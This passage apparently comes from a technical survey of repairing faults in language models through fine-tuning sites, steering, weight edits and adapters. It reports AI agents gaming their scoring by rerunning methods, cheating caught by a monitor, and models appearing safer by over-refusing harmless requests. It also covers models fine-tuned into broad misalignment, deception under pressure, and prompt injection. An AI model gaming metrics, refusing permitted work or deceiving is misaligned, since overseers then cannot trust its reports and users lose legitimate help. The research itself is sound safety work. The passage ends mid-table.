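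After being trained in this way on 1,000 facts with AdaLoRA, a low-rank method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct retained 3.8% of them. It retained 90.5% when training cycled repeatedly through all the facts, as ordinary fine-tuning does. A layer or matrix that performed badly in an older study may therefore just have had a bad training schedule.

With the schedule fixed, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B at each of 160 sites, one at a time. In each of the 32 layers they tried the whole layer, all the attention matrices, the whole MLP, the up matrix alone and the down matrix alone. They also swept Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The best site depended on the measure:

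| Measure | Best part of a layer | Best depth |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the edited questions | Nearly any, with the down matrix most consistent | Nearly any |
| Success on rewordings | Whole layer or whole MLP | Early layers, around 3–8, with a smaller peak around 20–25 |
| Maths, exam questions and translation | Up or down matrix alone | Early and late layers, with late ones better |

The model could learn the edits through training at nearly every site, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME worked at most layers. The sites differed in how well the edits generalised and how much else they damaged. Yang and colleagues had used only one question per fact and reasoned that training on more rewordings can improve generalisation, so they gave priority to avoiding damage. They recommend the down matrix in a late layer.

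The comparison between parts of a layer isn't quite fair because the parts differ in size. In Llama-3-8B, a whole layer has about 218 million weights and the down matrix 59 million. Changing more weights might by itself improve success on rewordings and damage other abilities, wherever those weights are. But size doesn't explain everything, because tuning the attention matrices preserved other abilities less well than tuning the down matrix, even though they have fewer weights (about 42 million in total).

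The best layer also differed between models of about the same size. Yang and colleagues chose the down matrix in layer 22 for Llama, the down matrix in layer 6 for Qwen, and all of layer 23 for Mistral. Late layers still gave strong results in Qwen, so their recommendation is a good starting point.

Choosing a layer may not be necessary. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) fine-tuned models without selecting particular layers, and matched or outperformed specialised editors when changing many facts at once. One of its two modifications to standard fine-tuning was to train only on the tokens of the new answer. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, dropped full-model and multi-layer tuning from their sweep because both performed badly and disrupted the model's general abilities. The two studies used different training procedures, and the 2024 paper aimed mainly at a better editing score,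 so damage elsewhere would have counted for less.

These experiments all involve teaching a model new facts, often a thousand at a time. Correcting sycophancy means changing only one habit, so the correction should be even easier to learn, and side effects would matter even more in choosing which layers and matrices to change.

### Choosing where to steer

The choice of site seems to matter more for a steering vector computed by averaging activations than for a trained correction. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared attention heads chosen by causal methods with heads chosen at random or by a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a head's output reveals the behaviour. With difference-of-means steering, at least one causal method did significantly better in 94% of comparisons. With ReFT, which trains a small low-rank change to the activations, the figure was 44%. Training can adapt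 the change to a mediocre site, which averaging activations cannot do.

#### Layers

Nguyen and colleagues propose a way to choose a layer without testing any steering. At each layer, they take the difference between the two activations in every contrastive pair, as for an ordinary steering vector, and treat each difference as a point. They connect the points by the shortest possible network of lines and choose the layer with the longest network, which is in effect the layer where the differences vary most. It isn't obvious why this should help, since averaging the differences to make a steering vector removes that variation. They prove that their score can rank layers in the opposite order to a common measure of how separable the two sets of activations are, but they don't prove that their order is better.

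Their experiments used six personality traits and measured the average probability of the answer that matches the trait. These are the results for steering at one layer:

| Model | No steering | Most separable layer | Random layer | Nguyen and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 72.8% | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3% | 61.1% | 63.9% | 64.9% |
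| Qwen-7B | 85.2% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 82.8% | 83.1% | 83.2% |

In Llama-8B, the chosen layer is clearly better than a random one, but in the two larger Qwen models the difference is at most 0.3 points. The most separable layer did worse than a random layer in three of the five models. This is an early sign that the layer where a trait is easiest to read may not be the one that controls it.

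Nguyen and colleagues report that their method beat LayerNavigator, an earlier method for selecting layers, in 10 of 15 comparisons and tied in one, using the better of their method's two versions in each comparison. The default version alone won seven, tied one and lost seven.

W2S-Multi tests steering at candidate layers on labelled examples and learns from the results which layers to use for each input. It averaged 81.3%, against 78.9% for the same paper's default method, but the complete evaluation took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4. A developer repairing one known fault can surely wait the extra 7.5 minutes.

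#### Heads

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested head selection on three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks: making the model refuse, be less sycophantic, or write in verse. For each method, they tried ten steering strengths and twelve proportions of heads, from 1% to all of them. They counted a reply as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and was relevant and fluent.

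Averaged over all these settings, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by activation patching, 34% with heads chosen by probes and 27% with random heads. But that average includes many settings that nobody would use. In the refusal task on Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, with the best strength for each method, steering the 5% of heads chosen by patching succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 68% for a random 5%, so localization reduced the number of heads needed. But steering a random 10% of heads, or every head at low strength, succeeded 94% of the time.

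The sycophancy task was even easier. Steering a random 3% of the heads in the same Qwen model achieved 100% success. The researchers acknowledge that simple behaviours like these may not need precise steering, but they expect it to help with more ambitious goals, such as controlling several behaviours at once.

The researchers measured these results on the same 50 pairs of prompts they used to choose the heads and compute the vectors. On a different sycophancy dataset, in which experts share opinions, success fell to 10–30%. A model can also succeed on the haiku task by being more critical whether or not the poem deserves it, so even 100% success doesn't show that the correction was narrow.

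Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found stronger evidence for choosing individual attention heads. They tracked the steering vectors for six personas, including a sycophantic one, through two models and found that the vectors' direction changed sharply after one attention layer in each. They scored each head in that layer by how much it contributed to the layer's overall vector. The same three heads scored highest for every persona: heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Setting the highest-scoring heads to zero in the Qwen model sharply weakened the personas, while zeroing random heads did not.

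They then compared steering the three heads with steering the residual stream or the whole attention output. The score was the average effect achievable while a judge model rated the text's coherence at least 80 out of 100. Steering the three heads did best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. It scored 91.5 at suppressing Llama's sycophancy, against 58.2 for steering the whole attention output.

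Tallini and colleagues tested this method and got a much weaker result. It lowered Llama-8B's sycophancy score only from 80.9 to 80.2 at its published strengths. They attribute such weak effects to those strengths and to the method's use of a single layer.

LocUS chooses attention heads from all layers by their link to particular words. Each word that a model can write has a direction in the residual stream that makes the word more likely. LocUS scores each head by how well a few directions for relevant words, such as insults, can reproduce its output. It keeps the heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average, which are at most about 5% of all heads, and restricts the steering vector in each one to those directions.

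LocUS had a stronger effect than difference-of-means steering applied at every layer in eight of nine combinations of model and task. LocUS also had higher perplexity in most cases, so some of that advantage came with a loss of fluency. The toxicity test on Mistral-7B is a fairer comparison because both methods had a perplexity of 8.2. In that test, LocUS reduced toxic replies from 23.7% to 2.0%, while steering reduced them to 6.0%.

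The ninth combination was sycophancy in Llama-8B, where LocUS raised the score from 80.9 to 83.8 and steering every layer raised it to 82.5. Tallini and colleagues note that LocUS works only when a behaviour shows in the choice of words. This seriously limits its use on the helium fault, because the same word, "hydrogen", is a sycophantic answer to one user and the correct answer to a different question.

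#### Single numbers

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered single numbers within an attention head. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 70.5% without steering on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Steering one whole head of 128 numbers raised this to 71.6% or 73.7%, depending on the method. They then steered one in every four of the head's numbers separately, and the best one raised the score to 74.5%.

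The result shows that a vector can mix useful and harmful changes. It also shows a weakness of keeping the best result from a sweep, since the best of 32 attempts looks good partly by luck. In Feng and colleagues' example, steering this number made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. That change is right when the answer is yes, but on a test where "yes" is correct more often than "no", it would raise accuracy even if the model's understanding had not improved.

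### A protocol for choosing a site

Luck can substantially inflate the best score in a large sweep. Suppose all 160 sites are equally good, each fixing 70% of cases, and a developer tests each on 100 examples. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best site would score about 82% by luck. Testing every site on the same examples makes the errors more similar, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

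A sound procedure for the helium fault would therefore be:

1. Collect failing examples, in which a user's wrong suggestion changes a correct answer, and passing examples, in which the user is right or makes no suggestion. Divide them into three sets, one for building the correction, one for choosing the site and one for the final test.
2. Draw up candidate sites. These might be heads from activation patching, a late down matrix because it has worked before, and a few layers spread through the model.
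3. Build a correction at each candidate site and at random sites of equal size. For steering, match the number of heads or layers. For adapters, match the parameters and report the rank. Tune the strength as carefully at the random sites as at the candidates.
4. Choose the site on the second set, counting both the failures it fixes and the passing examples it breaks.
5. Run the chosen correction and the random ones once on the third set. This set should include new subjects and new kinds of pressure, such as "Are you sure?", and attacks too, since the best steering layer can change under attack.

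Comparing the chosen site with random ones shows whether localization helped. If a developer tests one chosen site against 19 random ones, a chosen site that is no better than the rest has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. Without this control, the 3% of heads that completely solved the haiku task could easily have been mistaken for a sycophancy circuit.

The passing examples matter as much as the failing ones, because most sites can learn most corrections and success on failing examples may not show which site is best. Broad benchmarks may not show this either. Izawa and colleagues found that, for all personas but one, MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5% even at strengths where the text had become incoherent.

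### From small models to large ones

Nearly all these sweeps used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the exact sites certainly don't transfer between models. The best choice was layer 22 in one 8-billion-parameter model and layer 6 in a 7-billion-parameter one. Experiments on a small model also can't establish how concentrated a behaviour will be in a larger one. When Izawa and colleagues examined a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, they again found style heads, but in several layers instead of one. They suggest that larger models may spread such functions more widely, although these two models also differed in design.

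The benefit of choosing carefully where to steer may also shrink in larger models. At reducing sycophancy, Tallini and colleagues' method beat steering every layer by 26.6 points in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but by only 3.8 points in the 67-billion-parameter version. They nevertheless describe the overall pattern as unchanged.

Yang and colleagues' method worked in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Their rule can therefore pick a good enough site in a large model, but this result doesn't show that the site is the best one.

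A full sweep also takes more compute on larger models. A model with 80 layers of the same design as Llama-3.1-8B has 560 matrices to try, and each trial needs more compute. Attribution patching needs only three passes per pair of prompts, however many heads the model has, so a developer could use it to choose a short list of sites and then test only those and the random ones.

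## Case studies of repairing a known fault

Published repairs rarely follow that whole protocol. Most developers only want to remove the fault, so they stop when something works and report the attempt that worked. The repairs described here are documented in enough detail to follow each from diagnosis to result. One removes looping from a small model by editing its weights directly, and the others train LoRA adapters to reduce sycophancy and deception.

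### A small model that loops

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million parameters, reasons in text before it answers. It is prone to looping, a fault its documentation warns about. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make this model better at mathematics without gradient training.

Astra worked in a Python environment with the model's weights loaded. It could run the model up to 50 times, each time on a batch of texts or practice problems. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that 85 of the first 96 answers hit the length limit of 32,768 tokens, so the fault was easy to see.

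The MIT researchers released Astra's full logs. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the steps:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same reasoning, but one made progress and the other looped.
2. It ran all eight through the model and recorded the residual stream for every token at one layer.
3. It subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the looping texts and scaled the result to length 1. This is the loop direction, b.
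4. It edited the MLP down matrices in layers 15 and 19 to write less of b, and compared different strengths on fresh batches of practice problems.

The first three steps compute a steering vector by the usual difference-of-means method, using only four pairs. The last step puts that vector into the weights.

Each down matrix in this model has 3,584 columns of 1,024 numbers, and the MLP's output is a weighted sum of those columns. Writing w_j for column j, Astra's edit was

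w_j' = w_j − β(b·w_j)b

where b·w_j is the amount of b in the column and β is the strength. If a column writes 2 units of b, β = 1 reduces that to 0 and β = 6 turns it into −10. Astra tried several versions:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| Every column, β = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, β = 2 | 43% |
| Every column, β = 3 | 48% |
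| 64 columns per layer, β = 6 | 55% |

The random-direction control suggests that merely disturbing these two layers doesn't stop the looping. The 7-point gap between the last two rows is less convincing. If every batch had 96 problems, like the first, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Astra chose the last version. It edited the 64 columns in each layer that contributed the most to b on looping text, a total of 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

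The edit raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1% and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 13.8% to 67.1%. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, even though Astra had tuned the edit only on mathematics. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

The repair is incomplete, since a third of the answers still reached the length limit before finishing. If nearly all the correct answers were among the roughly 67% that finished, the model solved about 72% of those problems. It was clearly much better at mathematics than its original score indicated.

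This was a direct low-rank edit rather than fine-tuning. Astra used the practice problems to diagnose the fault and compare edits, but did not use gradients to update the weights.

IT之家 also reports a test on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops. Astra's best edit raised Gemma's MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%, or four to five more problems out of 500. According to Barry, the MIT researchers' interpretation is that an edit can remove an obstacle hiding an ability but can't add an ability the model lacks. The Gemma result fits this, though Gemma is also smaller than Qwen and has a different design. Trying to fix the mistakes Qwen makes when it doesn't loop would test the interpretation more directly.

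Side effects are hard to see in these results because the original model did so badly. Even if the edit had slightly damaged the model's algebra, the score would still have risen enormously, because most of the original model's answers never finished. To detect such damage, a developer would have to compare the two models on problems that the original could finish. The developer should also test tasks where repetition is correct, such as writing a song with a chorus, because these three benchmarks are poor tests of that ability.

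The main comparison used the same sampling settings before and after the edit. This isolates the edit's effect, but a developer choosing a fix would also want to know how well a simple penalty on repeated tokens works.

### Finding the edit in a minute

Astra needed about 15 minutes to find the loop direction and about eight hours to choose the columns and strength. Barry found a much quicker way to choose them.

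Astra's edit adds (a·h)b to the residual stream at each token. Here h is the MLP's hidden activation, and entry j of a is −β(b·w_j) if column j is edited and 0 otherwise. Like any rank-1 edit, it steers with a strength that depends on the input. A good a should make a·h large and negative when the model is looping and almost zero when it is reasoning productively.

Both requirements are linear in a, so Barry wrote them as a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem:

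- Minimize the sum of the absolute values in a.
- For looping tokens, require a·h ≤ −δ.
- For productive tokens, require |a·h| ≤ ε.

The constants δ and ε set how strongly the edit must push looping tokens and how much it may disturb productive ones. No choice of a satisfies every constraint, so the program penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to make most entries of a exactly zero, so this also selects the columns.

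Barry drew the constraints from the model's own answers, taking looping tokens from deep inside a loop and productive tokens from well before any loop began. The productive tokens serve the same purpose as the users who are right in the helium example.

After the first solution, Barry kept the eight most influential columns in each layer and solved again. Each solution took about a minute. He also tried a second loop direction, for which a simple repetition detector labelled the model's own text, so that neither the direction nor the columns required a language model to choose them. These are his results:

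| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

Barry's results for Astra's edit are close to the original results, which makes the main finding considerably more credible. The linear program did about as well while changing one-eighth as many weights.

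Both of Barry's edits used Astra's two layers, 15 and 19, so this comparison doesn't show that those layers are special. Edits of the same size at randomly chosen layers would test that. Some of them might well succeed, because many sites worked in the sweeps of factual edits.

The dependence on the input may not matter much either. Barry reports that a steering vector has the same effect, and the 4,096-weight edit in *A Bias in Disguise* also adds a nearly constant vector. Looping is probably easier to correct by steering than sycophancy is, because a constant push away from looping is unlikely to do much harm to text that isn't looping, while a constant push away from agreement harms every user who is right.

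The Qwen repair is one of eight experiments in the MIT post. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the experiments vary in strength. Some cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. The repair is supported by three full benchmarks and a second set of measurements from Barry, so the evidence for it is much stronger than for the toy-problem experiments.

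### Training away sycophancy

Sycophancy needs more care to correct because agreeing with the user is often right. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) found a small set of attention heads that affect sycophancy and fine-tuned only those, to avoid the loss of general ability that can come from tuning a whole model.

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, relied instead on carefully chosen training data. Their paper, *A3*, describes an AI agent that starts with a single example of a fault and produces a repaired model.

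The agent first works out how far the fault extends. It proposes a hypothesis about which kinds of request cause the failure, generates 20 requests that should trigger it and 20 harmless counterparts, and tests the model on them. It then changes the hypothesis slightly and repeats the test. In these experiments it ran ten rounds of five or six hypotheses, producing 1,000 to 1,200 requests meant to trigger the failure and as many harmless ones. It kept some hypotheses out of training so that the final test included kinds of request the model had not trained on.

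For sycophancy, most of the examples were conversations in which a user rejected a correct answer. In the harmless counterparts, the user correctly objected to the assistant's wrong first answer. The training therefore covered both mistaken and valid objections, which the model has to distinguish if the helium fault is to be repaired.

The agent trained a LoRA adapter on a mixture of these examples and ordinary assistant data. Over 30 attempts, it adjusted the rank, scale, learning rate, number of passes through the data and proportions of the mixture. It did not vary the layers or matrix types.

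Zhang and colleagues aimed for a failure rate below 5% and a drop of no more than 1% in capability scores, and they wanted the model to resist users who were right as rarely as possible. On the unfamiliar kinds of request, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the adapter failed in 5.3% of cases and wrongly resisted in 1.1%. With 20 examples in the prompt instead of training, it failed in 35% and wrongly resisted in 2.3%.

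They also tested the model on benchmarks that the agent had not written, and applied the same method to political bias:

| Measure | Original | Repaired for sycophancy | Repaired for political bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% | – |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% | – | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.9% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| GPQA | 31.5% | 33.5% | 31.2% |

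Scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two difficult exam-style tests, barely changed. But each score has a margin of error of more than 2 points, so these results can't confirm that the model stayed within the 1% limit.

The sycophancy repair looks nearly complete on the agent's own test, with a failure rate of 5.3%, but the rate on the outside benchmark was 42.0%. Although the two tests define failure differently, an adapter that had learned a general rule about when to agree should have done better on the benchmark. The unfamiliar requests in the agent's test probably still resembled its training requests, since the same process produced both.

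The method also repaired the model's vulnerability to nesting jailbreaks, which combine several simple tricks in one request to get harmful content. A simpler procedure generated many requests and trained the model on the 10% that drew the worst replies, but the model still failed on 12.7% of unfamiliar requests.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was harder to repair because training damaged its other abilities much more. With the settings that had worked for Qwen and a random mixture of examples, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%, close to chance on a test with up to ten options per question. An adapter's low rank therefore doesn't guarantee a narrow correction. The agent avoided this damage by devoting 85% of the training budget to ordinary assistant data, but the failure rate then fell by only a little over 2 points, and wrongful resistance by a little over 6.

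The choice of training examples also affected the result. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on data from an earlier sycophancy study, keeping the settings and the proportion of ordinary data unchanged, the model became more sycophantic than before training.

### An adapter that leaves the MLPs alone

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let AI agents choose how to repair faults. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes per attempt and shared their results. They could use LoRA, steering or any other intervention, except copying answers from a stronger model.

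Across ten faults, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. On each benchmark, a method was scored by the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

Deception in Gemma-2-2B is the case most relevant to targeted adapters. The model answers a factual question correctly but contradicts itself under pressure. For example, it might say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then fail to correct the error when continuing a document that says the capital is Sydney.

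The fault probably doesn't come from a missing fact. One of the human proposals in the study cites an experiment in which copying activations from a prompt without pressure into a run with pressure raised Gemma-2-2B's resistance from 49% to 86%.

The best automated method trained a rank-8 adapter on the attention query, key, value and output matrices and froze the MLPs. The rationale was that factual knowledge sits largely in the MLPs, while the fault lies in how the model routes information from the prompt. The method's description doesn't mention limiting the adapter to particular layers.

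The agent built pairs of training prompts that were identical except for one planted statement, such as the name of a capital, which was true in one prompt and false in the other. The model had to correct the false statement and carry on after the true one, so the adapter couldn't succeed just by contradicting whatever the prompt contained. The model itself generated all the target answers, and the whole set had 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

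Anthropic reports that the agents closed 82% of the gap on deception in one run and 85% on average over several runs. Proposals from six human researchers closed 20% on average, though the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The best human proposal, like the agents' method, trained only attention matrices. This doesn't establish whether leaving out the MLPs helps, because neither method was compared with an otherwise identical adapter that included them.

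The improvement was smaller in open-ended conversations. Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, has one model invent scenarios to provoke a fault and then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5 on deception, and the winning method scored 5.7. A method from the middle of the rankings scored 5.4, so benchmark gains beyond that method's level apparently brought no further benefit on this test.

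### Steering a teacher

For sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, the agents found a way to combine steering with training. The best method works in three steps:

1. Make a copy of the model, to act as a teacher, and steer its activations away from the sycophantic direction.
2. Run the teacher on the training prompts and record the probability it gives to each possible next token.
3. Train the original model, without steering, to match those probabilities.

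The finished model needs no steering vector, because training has put the teacher's behaviour into its weights. Matching probabilities also gives the student more information than copying a single reply. If the steered teacher gives "helium" a probability of 0.8 and "hydrogen" 0.1, the student can learn both numbers.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured how much each method contributed by repeating the search with some methods forbidden. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last column is the third benchmark score, calculated from the two they report and the overall score, which is the geometric mean of all three.

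| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback on users' work | Personal disputes | Factual answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% | about 4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% | about 2% |
| The same, plus matching a teacher's probabilities | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% | about 8% |
| Any method, including a steered teacher | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% | about 8% |

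Most of the improvement came from matching a teacher's probabilities. The final gain of 7.7 points, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute chiefly to steering, is less certain because each result comes from a single search. In a related experiment, repeating the same search changed the score by more than the differences between conditions, which reached nearly nine points.

The last column matters most for the helium fault because it covers factual questions where the user states a belief. On these questions, even the best method closed only about 8% of the gap, and steering the teacher added nothing. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of steering came from personal disputes, where a sycophantic model tells users who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. The steering direction may have captured a tendency to flatter people more than a tendency to give up correct answers.

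Sycophancy had the lowest overall score of the ten faults, while the agents closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. Training an adapter on a few thousand examples can be enough to repair some faults but can leave others mostly in place.

### A loose test for lost abilities

The August study checked each repaired model on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. It rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model.

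The test is loose because it uses so few questions, and a score could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the test rejected the method. All ten reported methods passed, but IFEval scores fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of the faults. The GSM8K score fell by 10.0 points in the repair for reward hacking.

Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all ten. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, and the results were independent, the probability of ten falls would be 1 in 1,024. The results weren't fully independent, because the tests reused the same 200 prompts and several repairs started from the same model, but the pattern still suggests a real loss. In its summary, Anthropic nevertheless says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

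The designer of the deception method anticipated that a model trained to ignore misleading text in a prompt might also learn to ignore legitimate instructions. To prevent this, the designer included training examples of following formatting instructions and did not apply the adapter to the MLPs. The method still had one of the five largest drops in IFEval score.

Refusing too many requests is another easy way for a model to appear safe. In a week-long search on the 32-billion-parameter model GLM-4-32B, Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored ten kinds of bad behaviour together and rejected any model that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original. Of the 73 rejected models, 69 failed this check. The highest-scoring rejected model closed 64.5% of the gap on sycophancy, while the best accepted model closed 16.7%.

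The rejected model scored 1.87 for excessive refusal on a scale from 1 to 10, above the strict limit of 1.02. Some developers might accept that much refusal, but they wouldn't know they had the choice if a table listed only the sycophancy score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. They warn that the methods may have harmed abilities outside mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following.

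### Selection, budgets and easy faults

Each reported repair in the August study is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates its score, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. Agents learned to exploit this by rerunning the same method to try for a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". These reruns made up 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that a monitor found.

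A search can also find a method that works only on the benchmark it was meant to improve. The agents were given a single benchmark for prompt injection, a fault in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. Their method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other tests of the same fault, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means it did worse than no training.

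The projects also don't show which kind of correction works best for a given amount of effort. Astra spent ten hours on its edit, but the published comparison doesn't include a LoRA adapter given the same practice problems and time. Zhang and colleagues compared their adapter with putting examples in the prompt, but not with steering. The agents in the August study could choose steering and used it in 24% of their methods, usually combined with training. If steering rarely won on its own, the reason might be its limits or just how much effort the agents put into it.

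The faults in these case studies may be easier to repair than most. Looping, for example, can be found automatically with a repetition detector, shifts the model's activations in a consistent direction, and makes nearly every answer worse. In the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose pairs of faults and models that left plenty of room for improvement. They excluded any benchmark on which the untrained model scored below 5%, because the model might lack the ability entirely. They also required at least 25 scorable test cases per benchmark. A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations would be much harder to repair in this way, since a developer might have only a handful of failures to learn from and no benchmark for checking whether the repair had worked.

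## Models given a fault on purpose, then repaired

The looping in Qwen and the sycophancy in Llama were unintended, so nobody could say for certain which training data had caused them or which weights were responsible. Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by making a model organism, which is a sound model that they train to have a known fault, often with a small adapter in one layer. They then test ways of detecting or repairing the fault, knowing what caused it and which weights changed. They also still have the original model, which shows how a fully repaired one should behave.

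Most of the deliberately flawed models described here have emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Studying them therefore also tests the assumption that changing few weights changes little behaviour, which makes targeted adapters attractive.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the discovery, Evans (2025) reports that such models expressed sympathy for Nazism and that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1.

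At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the experiment to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on wrong car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

Each model's score was the share of its answers to 44 unrelated prompts that a grader judged malicious or judged to promote illegal or unethical acts. The score was 17.7% after training on insecure code and 61.5% after training on subtly wrong health advice. Mild misalignment still appeared when only some of the training data was bad: a quarter of the health examples or three quarters of the code examples.

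### One layer is enough

Researchers repeated the insecure-code training on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 64-layer coding model, but changed only one layer at a time. They tried adapters of rank 4 and rank 32 in layers 21, 31, 41 and 51. Even a rank-32 adapter on all seven matrices of a layer would have about 4.2 million parameters, or 0.013% of the model's total.

GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment and coherence. Misalignment was strong with an adapter in layer 21 or 41, moderate in layer 31 and almost absent in layer 51, and it was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4. Every adapter also made the model less coherent, and the one in layer 21 sometimes made it write unrequested code. This incoherence made misalignment harder to measure. The researchers read the answers that scored very low on both scales and found most too incoherent to count as either aligned or misaligned.

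Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) induced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad advice in ordinary language instead of insecure code. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for earlier ones. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a single rank-1 adapter on one MLP down-projection matrix was enough to cause the misalignment. That adapter has 18,944 parameters, about one for every 780,000 weights in the model.

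The choice of layer mattered in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a July 2025 follow-up from the same group. Steering with a difference of means caused the most misalignment in layers 20 to 28 of this model's 48, and single-layer adapters also worked best there. Adapters in layers 29 to 31 sometimes produced bad advice only in the field they were trained on, but they produced little of it. Rank-1 adapters above layer 31 had no effect.

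### What an extracted vector leaves out

The researchers also tried to reduce each of their single-layer, rank-32 adapters for the 32-billion-parameter coding model to a steering vector. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on an unrelated task and took the difference between their activations at every token. They averaged the differences that pointed in similar directions, then scaled this average and added it to the original model's activations.

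| Layer | Misalignment with the adapter | Strength used for the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Strong | 150 |
| 31 | Moderate | 35 |
| 41 | Strong | 20 |
| 51 | Almost none | No misalignment found |

The steered models were misaligned in similar ways to the fine-tuned ones. They gave totalitarian answers about ruling the world and recommended scams to people who needed money. But at the same level of misalignment, models steered with a vector were less coherent than those fine-tuned with an adapter.

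One reason is that averaging discards whatever varies with the input. The unrelated task may be another, because the adapter might do very little on text from that task. The recorded shift would then be small and partly irrelevant, which would help explain why one vector had to be multiplied by 150.

The researchers suggest that the fault may be distributed over several layers, so no vector at one layer can capture it. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because each adapter caused the fault from a single layer and the vector that failed was an average. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a constant vector trained by gradient descent at layer 24 of the 14-billion-parameter model did cause general misalignment. Similarly, in image generators, fitted vectors recovered far more of the effect of tuning than averaged ones did.

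### Why the broad fault is easier to learn

The same follow-up tried to produce a model that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise normal. Training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice didn't achieve this. Adding good advice from other fields didn't either, because the model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad, and with a smaller share it didn't learn to give the bad advice.

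What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine:

loss = (loss on bad medical advice) + λ × (KL divergence on other subjects)

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case the original and fine-tuned models' distributions over the next token. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The constant λ sets how heavily training penalises disagreement.

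| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
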